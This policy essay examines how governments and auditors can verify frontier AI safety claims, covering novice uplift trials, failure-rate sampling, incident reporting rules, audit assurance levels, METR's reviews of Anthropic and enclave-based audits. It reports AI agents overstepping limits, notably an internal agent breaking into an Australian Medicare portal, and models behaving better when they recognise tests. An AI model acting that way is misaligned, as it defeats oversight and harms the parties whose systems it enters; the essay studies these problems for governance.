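In the laboratory, the models often suggested the wrong materials for the DNA work, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A government that relied on benchmark scores from the same period might have concluded that any novice with a chatbot now had an expert's help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks hard troubleshooting questions, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged about 22%.

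The models may still have helped. Participants who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The uncertainty was even greater on the main outcome because only nine people finished. That result is compatible with the models having cut the completion rate by three quarters, and also with their having more than doubled it.

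A developer could therefore say, truthfully, that a trial had found "no significant difference", when the trial was too small to find one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives about 317 people per group, or more than 630 in all, roughly four times as many as took part. Counting intermediate steps is a cheaper solution, since far more people reach them. At a minimum, the biological testing clause should make developers publish the range of effects that their trial can't rule out.

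The trial is also out of date, because its models were the best available in mid-2025 and those of December 2026 are far more capable. Benchmarks overstated how much a chatbot could help a novice then, but the gap may be narrower now. A trial like this takes two months, so a developer would have to plan it well before release, or run a shorter version for each new model and the full one once a year.

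### Models that behave differently under test

The Panel reported that some models can recognise a test. These models may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. This affects tests of behaviour most, because good conduct during a test may be weak evidence of good conduct afterwards. The problem usually becomes apparent only when a released system does something it showed no sign of doing in tests.

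Making tests more like ordinary use reduces the problem but is not guaranteed to eliminate it. A baseline should give good behaviour in tests less weight than a long record of good behaviour in use.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Testers can miss a rare failure if they run too few trials, even when the model is honest and the test is well designed. If an agent completes 300 test tasks without exceeding its authority, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below 1%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to filter tests.

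Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The agent would pass the 300-task test 97% of the time. If people used it a million times a day, it would exceed its authority about 100 times a day, and the first case would come, on average, about 15 minutes after launch.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials show no failure | Clean trials needed to rule the rate out | Failures a day at a million uses |
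|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 99.97% | about 3 million | 1 |

Most of those failures would be trivial, such as an agent opening a folder it didn't need, but the developer can't know in advance which ones will matter. If an agent task costs $5 to run and check (a made-up but plausible figure), 30,000 trials cost $150,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Three million trials cost $15 million, and someone also has to notice the one failure among them.

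Beyond a certain point, only ordinary use supplies enough trials. One day with a million uses provides more than 3,000 times as many trials as the 300-task test, but the developer learns nothing from them unless someone examines what happened.

### Learning from weather forecasts

Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, told the Geneva session on safety that people come to trust a weather forecast by checking whether it works: "we have a forecast, we have a reality", according to the United Nations transcript. Meteorologists call this verification, a different sense of the word from an outsider's check on a claim. Saulo added that it requires measurements on the ground, and that a model may be reliable for one kind of weather but not for another, such as extreme events or dust storms.

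A test result can also serve as a forecast. Suppose a developer predicts from its tests that its agent will exceed its authority in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks. After a month, reviewers examine 200,000 randomly chosen tasks and find 60 failures, where the forecast allowed for about 20. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so either the test was wrong or people are using the agent for things the test left out. If the developer's next two forecasts are also three times too low, it would be sensible for a regulator to triple the fourth.

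AI tests are harder to check than weather forecasts. Anyone can measure rainfall, but most records of what an AI system did are on the developer's servers, mixed with customers' private information. Models with public weights have no central record of use. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe by waiting for enough catastrophes to compare it with. Meteorologists have a milder version of this problem with extreme storms, because they can study past ones.

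A member of the Panel from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, told the same session that evidence from real use is usually more informative to evaluators than benchmark scores. She also said that scientists still need methods for deciding what to collect and how to protect privacy and commercial secrets. Random sampling would help measure common failures, but governments need developers to report each case of a rare and serious failure.

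### Which events developers have to report

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close to it. The United Arab Emirates' adviser complained in Geneva that different groups track incidents separately and voluntarily, with no legal duty to report, so nothing guarantees that regulators elsewhere will learn from one country's incidents. The EU and California already had a legal duty to report, but the adviser was right that lessons aren't guaranteed to reach other countries.

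| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Closely follows California |
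| First report due | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | The state |

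A company that meets the shortest reporting deadline will meet the others, but the definitions of a reportable incident are harder to reconcile. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers and hurt nobody, the company might have to report it within five days under EU rules but not at all under California's.

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) is essentially a form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, covering details such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. It sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to file a report. This makes it easy for governments to adopt, because two countries can use the same form even if they disagree about which events to report. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in Geneva that incident reports should record details of the people harmed so that they can later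 get redress.

Near misses, events that nearly caused harm, get less attention in law than they should. Bas Hennis, who writes for a firm that trains companies to comply with AI rules, points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that the EU's AI Act never mentions them. The Code mentions them three times, as information for identifying risks, as grounds for reassessing a developer's safety framework, and as grounds for updating its report on a model.

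The article was prompted by a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the European Commission, although nobody had died and no infrastructure had failed. In an earlier piece, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026), Hennis had concluded that the event fell below the Act's threshold. The Code may have made the decision to report easier, because it states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and every reporting law should include the same statement.

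Even so, outsiders can't tell whether the company reported on time. The activity dated from the spring and, according to a Reuters story that Hennis cites, OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. Neither the company nor the Commission would say when the report arrived. A deadline is much more useful if the regulator publishes the dates when a developer learned of the incident and when it reported it.

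OpenAI has since begun to publish more than the law requires. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. In mid-October it disclosed four more incidents. This is to OpenAI's credit, and a company that publishes its failures shouldn't look worse than one that hides them. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company rated two of the cases "critical" and did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

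### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

The best-documented of these delays concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, got in early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public files.

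OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company first told someone in Australia 29 days after that, at 2.42 am on 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for public reports of security flaws. OpenAI explained in the email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

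Staff at Services Australia noticed the email about a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He set up a taskforce to review the incident and said it would inform a planned law on AI standards. Officials had found no sign that the breach affected any individual, but they were still investigating the files that the agent wrote to the server.

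Existing AI laws probably wouldn't have made OpenAI tell Australia sooner. The incident probably falls outside California's definition, since the agent injured nobody and wasn't deceiving its developer. New York's law follows California's and isn't yet in force. Under the EU Code, the incident was arguably a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, OpenAI had to report it within five days of learning about it, or by about 17 August. But the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, and the Code doesn't require that office to warn Australia.

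### What a common rule would have required

To cover this case, a common rule would need a definition of a reportable incident that doesn't depend on harm. An AI system getting into someone else's computers without permission should be reportable even if it takes nothing of value. The rule should also apply to systems that a company uses only internally, like the agent in this case.

It would then need a deadline, and New York's 72 hours is a reasonable choice. A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have given Australia the news by 15 August, 26 days before the email. But most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten that part of the delay, and it slightly rewards companies that don't look for breaches. So the rule should also make developers screen the records of any agent with internet access within, say, seven days.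 The table shows how the Medicare case would have gone under such a rule if the screening had worked.

| Step | What happened | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 19 June |
| The developer identifies the breach | By 12 August | 26 June |
| The developer notifies the agency and a national contact point | 10 September, agency only | 29 June |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | Within a day of the notice |
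| The public learns of it | 24 September | Within 30 days of the notice, once the flaw is closed |

People can't read billions of runs, so automated tools would have to screen for suspicious ones, and those tools will miss some. A rule can't guarantee that the search succeeds, but it can require a developer to search and to keep the records, so that an investigator can later tell whether the search was serious.

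To make sure somebody reads the notices, each country would name one contact point, staffed at all hours, which would have to acknowledge every notice and pass it on within a day. This part of the rule would bind governments, and Australia's own handling shows why it should. The first notice could be short, covering what the developer asked the system to do, what the system got into, what it changed there, and which version was running with which safeguards. Fuller details on the OECD's form could follow within a month.

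Companies will object, with some justification, that agents run into access restrictions constantly and that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. Developers could instead log failed attempts and summarise them every three months, but they would have to report a successful break-in within 72 hours. The log would have included the agent's failed attempts on the health statistics agency. If someone had been reading such a log in June, they might have looked at what the agent did next.

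Support for better incident reporting is growing. Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for it at a Security Council meeting in September, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

### When to test again

An incident should also send the developer back to its tests, because it may show that they were measuring the wrong thing. So should many changes to a system after release. The biological testing clause left these to an Annex D, which might look like this:

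| Change | What the developer must repeat |
|---|---|
| Any further training of the model | The screening test and the attempts to get past safeguards |
| A new tool, or permission to act without a person's approval | Agent tests with the new tool or permission |
| A larger token budget, longer memory or agents working in teams | Agent tests at the new limits |
| A filter removed, weakened or replaced | All the attempts to get past safeguards |
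| Publication of the weights | The comparison with safeguards off, after testers have tried to retrain the model |
| A serious incident, or more failures in use than the tests predicted | The test that should have predicted it, after correcting its faults |
| A new public method for jailbreaking or prompting | Safeguard or ability tests that use the method |
| Six months since the last full set of tests | Everything |

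Some of these triggers can apply even when the developer has changed nothing, because a model can become more dangerous when someone outside the company finds a better way to use it.

The EU Code already contains some of these triggers, including incidents and near misses. It also generally calls for an updated report every six months on a company's most capable models. It leaves more to the developer's judgment than Annex D would, which suits a code written for companies that cooperate.

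Developers adjust their systems constantly, and a full round of tests for every adjustment would cost more than it was worth. But if each version only has to resemble the one before it, a long series of small changes can add up to a very different system that nobody has fully tested. Developers should therefore compare each version with the last one that went through everything. If its screening score has risen by more than five points since then, the full tests would be due again. (The five points, like the six months, is a guess that experience could correct.)

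Repeating a small test after an update will usually miss a rare failure that has become ten times more common. If the rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a 300-task test will still show no failures about three times in four. A gradual release is much more likely to reveal the change. A developer with a million uses a day could give the new version to 1% of its users, or 10,000 uses a day. Reviewers who checked all of them would expect to find one failure on the first day at the old rate and ten at the new rate. The developer could then withdraw the update before the other 99% of users received it.

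## Having outsiders check a developer's claims

A developer that withdraws a faulty update relies on its own count of failures, just as it relied on its own tests before release. Somebody else has to check those numbers before a government can rely on them. One claim that needs such a check is the earlier developer's statement that its new model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon.

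### Auditing the biological weapon claim

The assessor first asks for something narrower than "no serious help", and the developer commits to this: with safeguards on, the system it releases will raise the share of Annex A tasks that untrained people complete by no more than five percentage points, compared with a search engine. It then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that breaks a claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. This one has five parts:

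1. The Annex A tasks include the steps that usually defeat people who try to make such a weapon. (Evidence: a review by biologists.)
2. Untrained people do at most five points better with the system than with a search engine. (A trial.)
3. People who try to get past the safeguards almost never succeed. (The 3,000 recorded attempts.)
4. The developer tested the same system that it will release. (Software records.)
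5. Attackers can't get hold of a version without safeguards. (Security reviews and a list of staff with access.)

The main claim depends on all five. If the assessor is 95% sure of each one, and mistakes in one are unrelated to mistakes in another, the assessor can be only about 77% (0.95⁵) sure that all five are true.

A second, separate reason to think the model is safe raises confidence. Suppose tests with the safeguards off suggest that the model lacks the knowledge to be useful to an attacker, and the assessor is 80% sure of that. Parts 3 and 5 then matter only if this finding is wrong, and overall confidence rises to about 84%.

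Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this kind of argument for a different danger. It rates severe, widespread and undetected misalignment as "very unlikely", based on four claims with weaker wording, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Four modest reasons can together make a strong case if they are independent, so an assessor should ask whether a single mistake would undermine several of them. One candidate, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

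Next, the assessor tests the evidence. Under the biological testing clause, the assessor repeats at least a tenth of the 3,000 attempts to get past the safeguards. Suppose the developer recorded ten successful attacks as failures, and each would succeed again. The chance that a random 300 attempts would miss all ten is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the developer had hidden 30, the chance of missing them all would be about 4%. Repeating a tenth of the attempts will therefore probably expose widespread dishonesty but could well miss a few false records, so the assessor should also write some new attacks.

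The assessor should then interview staff without managers in the room. The assessor should ask whether anyone reran the trial after a bad result and who decided that the testers had tried hard enough. Other questions are whether any employee can use the model with its filters off and, if so, whether anyone reads the logs of that use.

Finally, the assessor sends the developer a draft. The developer can correct factual errors and add its objections, but it can't change the conclusions. The report should give separate verdicts on the claim and on the evidence, because a simple pass can hide problems with the evidence for a claim the assessor accepts. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research, but found that the company's February risk report did not establish this. METR relied partly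 on other evidence, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

### What each kind of access can settle

Assessors have "black-box" access if they can only send a model questions and read its answers, and "white-box" access if they can examine everything inside it, including the weights. "Gray-box" access falls between these. Access to documents and staff is just as important, since many of the claims in a safety case are about the company rather than the model.

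| Access | What it can settle about the weapon claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the product on sale answers the assessor's dangerous questions | What the model knows behind its filters |
| Private interface to several versions, including one without safeguards | How much an attacker would gain by removing the safeguards | Whether the developer supplied the right versions |
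| Weights and internal activity | Whether further training brings out hidden knowledge, and whether the model shows signs of underperforming on purpose | Whether the company has other, riskier models |
| Internal documents and logs | Whether the developer ran its tests as described and reported the bad results | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff | How people made decisions in practice, and what they left out of the records | Anything that staff don't know or won't say |

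None of this access shows whether Annex A contains the right tasks, which is part 1 of the safety case. That depends on biology and on how attackers work, and a government may know more about both than the developer does.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most assessors had no more access than ordinary users. It also warns that an accurate audit of one system can give a misleading picture of the company. A developer has many models at once, including research versions and tools for its own staff, and an assessor who clears the public product may never hear about the others. Filters on the public product also do little good if thieves can copy the weights from a badly protected server.

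### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its founding idea is that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI and its co-authors propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. The costs are their very rough estimates.

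| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Private interface to several versions, some documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled testers bring out; any deliberate concealment |
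| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, safety cases, samples of logs, staff from across the company | Sloppy work, cherry-picked results, policies that nobody follows | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; millions of dollars a year | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
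| 4. Very high | Continuous; millions of dollars a year | All of the above, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 would "possibly" be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 "possibly" in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

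At level 1, an auditor of the weapon claim could say that a few weeks of testing had found no serious help for novices. It takes a level 2 audit to reproduce some of the developer's own tests and check that the tested model is the one customers use. The biological testing clause requires both, so it needs something close to level 2. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin, so cost is a weak excuse.

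A company determined to lie could still pass at level 2. That is tolerable while audits mainly catch carelessness and wishful thinking. Level 2 would not be enough for a government that suspected a developer of hiding a model.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, forbids payment that depends on the result, and lets assessors choose their own methods. AEF-1 covers the terms on which assessors work, while AVERI's levels describe how deeply they look. A baseline needs both, because an assessment is of little use if the assessor sees very little or is afraid of the client.

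Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks much of this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible, which would also let other scientists judge the investigators. She is probably right about loss of control, where nobody has settled how to measure the danger. The weapon claim is easier to check, because a trial can produce a number that disproves it.

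### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most revealing outside check so far. It examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the change is due to AI, both directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold for acceleration.

METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic provided training data and metrics, forecasts and benchmark scores for models it had not released. METR called this access unprecedented. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. The assessment doesn't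 fit neatly into AVERI's levels. METR had access to documents and staff, as an auditor might at level 2, but for those models it did not have even the interface access that level 1 requires, so it could not rerun the tests behind the scores.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade, so the estimate is less informative about open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

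The public part of the evidence is mostly a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the other assumptions fitted the data about equally well. From the public evidence alone, a reader could conclude that the pace of progress had barely increased or had nearly tripled. METR's judgment also relied on evidence that the public can't see.

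METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and said this figure was very uncertain too. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this very little weight. That was sensible, because people who set up experiments 12 times faster still have to wait for the results, and many experiments will fail.

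Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR still said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

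Anthropic's reason for the redactions makes sense. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would be dangerous too. But a developer could give the same reason for hiding almost anything about this subject, and outsiders can't tell which redactions it justifies.

### The disagreement over the August report

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by a factor of less than two. METR could also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low but still thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less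 than two".

The public sentence was arguably true, but it was misleading because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Nobody who saw only the public version could have known how close the estimate was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. It disagrees about the company's early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for acceleration. The review may or may not have influenced that announcement.

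This is good evidence that independent checking is worthwhile, because an assessor with inside access found that a carefully worded public claim gave the wrong impression, and said so while agreeing with the company about the overall risk. This is weaker evidence that anyone has verified the speed-up. A government that wants to act on "twice as fast" has to trust both METR's judgment and the Anthropic data that METR itself had to take on trust.

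*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report. A baseline could make such access routine by requiring the assessor to give an unredacted copy to a regulator, or to a second assessor who would publish only whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. Neither option would require the company to show anything to its competitors.

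### Who pays, and who controls the text

Financial auditing provides the best-known warnings. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, which gave it a strong reason not to upset the client. Enron collapsed the next year after years of false accounts. The German payments company Wirecard failed in 2020, when €1.9 billion listed in its accounts as bank deposits turned out not to exist. Its auditor had relied for years on documents supplied through intermediaries instead of asking the bank directly. An AI assessor makes a similar mistake by accepting a developer's summary of its logs without sampling the original records.

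METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes a report can choose a friendlier assessor next time. AVERI isn't fully separate from the industry either. The Decoder reports that its first $7.5 million came partly from employees of AI companies, who Brundage says want more accountability.

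Auditors in other fields often limit how much of their income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI, because a firm that audited six developers for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and suggest that auditors could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

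It would be better if developers didn't choose their own auditors. They could pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body could assign each developer an assessor from an approved list. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards payment models broadly like this by the end of 2026. Under the White House Accord, the companies will instead have hired their own auditors by then.

Control over the published text matters as much as money, and the terms of METR's work with Anthropic varied widely over three months. In September, when METR (2026) summarised its checks on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit the summary. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, but the company removed nothing. For the November assessment,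 Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and it removed a lot, most likely because METR had seen far more that was worth hiding.

A baseline should let a developer remove details from an assessor's report but not conclusions, and the assessor should be free to say that something is missing. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the assessor should report that it could not verify the claim. Financial auditors do something similar when a client withholds records.

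Readers also need to know what a clean report means. Much of the public believes that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, which auditors have never promised. Readers would probably misunderstand a level 1 audit of the weapon claim in the same way unless it stated prominently that the developer could have hidden something.

### Time and people

METR had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1, along with Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. That may be enough for a preliminary look at a model that resembles its predecessors, but ten days is far too short to repeat anything like the two-month novice trial that Hong and colleagues ran. If the release date is fixed, the assessor has to cut the work to fit the time available. The biological testing clause avoids this by requiring the assessor's conclusion before release, and the developer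 can keep the wait short by bringing the assessor in during training.

The shortage of assessors is partly a matter of numbers, but the numbers are smaller than one might expect. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks. If six developers each needed four assessments of that size a year, the total would be 672 person-weeks, or about 15 people working full-time. (That leaves out laboratory trials, which need many more.)

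Finding 15 suitable people is the hard part. They have to understand how frontier models work, and some need to know about pathogens or computer security. Many people who understand these models hold shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. A lead auditor could also bring in a specialist firm for the biology. This is a sensible compromise for the next few years, provided the audit report names everyone involved and lists what they own.

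### What developers worry about

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An attacker who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards, so an assessor who stores a copy carelessly could cause the harm that the audit is meant to prevent. An assessor who visits several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. The answers to biology test questions can also be dangerous.

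Attackers also target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. It deserves credit for publishing this, but a developer could reasonably ask for proof of better protection before handing over weights.

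The usual approach is to bring the assessor to the evidence. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, says that the team's six members can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, on company computers and in company offices, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

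The drawback of testing on a developer's own computers is that the developer could see the assessor's secret questions and train its next model to answer them safely. Secure hardware could in principle hide the model from the assessor and the questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues say it has worked only on small systems that aren't in commercial use. Until it works on large ones, the contract should bar the developer from keeping the assessor's questions or training on them, and the assessor should replace the questions often.

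### Government institutes or private assessors

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for its income, and a law can give it the right to see records that a private assessor has to ask for. It may also have classified intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. But it has to compete with AI companies for staff, usually moves more slowly, and answers to ministers, who may want a favored domestic company to pass its assessment.

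Private assessors can specialise and hire faster, and several of them can check the same claim by different methods. But they have the problems with money and access described above. Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing while governments set the standards and punish bad auditors. American finance works in a similar way, with a board that Congress created to oversee auditors after the Enron scandal. If auditors regulated themselves, they would be checking their own work, which is the problem that outside auditing is meant to solve.

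The two groups already work together. METR is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

For the weapon claim, combining a private assessor with a government institute would work best. The private assessor could check parts 2 to 5 of the safety case by rerunning tests, reading logs and interviewing staff. The institute, using biologists who have security clearance, could check part 1 and judge whether the Annex A tasks are the ones that stop real attackers. It probably couldn't publish its reasons, so other governments would have to trust its answer.

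## Verifying between states that distrust each other

Chinese and American officials would have little reason to trust each other's assurances that a model is safe. Suppose the developer making the biological weapon claim is American and China wants to check it. An ordinary audit may not satisfy China, because the auditor works under American law and the US government could order it to hide a bad result. China could ask to send its own auditors, but they would need access to weights, logs and staff, which would also be useful for spying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that this much openness could compromise national security and speed up a race by transferring technology.

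Rivals therefore need ways to check each other's claims while seeing very little. Researchers from both countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists certain verification mechanisms among competitors' areas of common interest.

### What a rival would have to confirm

The clearest breakdown of the problem comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Applied to the weapon claim, it gives China four things to confirm:

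1. The developer trained the model as it says, with the amount of computation it says, and customers are using the same model that it submitted for testing.
2. That model passes the required tests.
3. The developer's known data centres did nothing else with their chips.
4. Nobody is training a more dangerous model in a data centre that China doesn't know about.

A developer can produce evidence to support claims about its declared model. The United States could not prove in the same way that it has no undeclared data centres, so China would have to search for them and find none. If China didn't search, the United States could submit a harmless model for testing and run a dangerous one elsewhere.

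### A test that keeps both sides' secrets

Many processors can set aside a protected area, or enclave, that encrypts everything inside it, so even the computer's owner can't read or change the contents. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the enclave uses this key to sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program it ran on which data.

The other ingredient is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. This is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight in a model changes the fingerprint, and the fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine the two in a test that would work roughly like this for the weapon claim:

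1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its model.
2. An enclave starts up with a testing program that both sides have inspected. It signs an attestation that it is running this program, and issues a new encryption key.
3. The developer encrypts its model with the key and sends it in. The Chinese testers do the same with their questions and grading code. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and calculates one overall score.
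5. It signs a statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes this in a public log.

China learns the score without seeing the model, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train its model to answer them. Releasing only one score also limits spying. A malicious test could hide information about the model in its score, but a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at eight bits each, total eight trillion bits, so stealing them this way would take more than a trillion tests. However, a few bits could still reveal the answer to one well-chosen question about the model.

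Testers can also use the log to check that the model customers use is the one that was tested. When a customer sends a request, an enclave checks that the model's fingerprint matches the logged one and signs the reply. Chinese testers could pose as customers and check the signature. This check doesn't cover models that the developer runs outside enclaves, such as those it uses in-house.

### What the prototype cost

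Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service. They used the smallest version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

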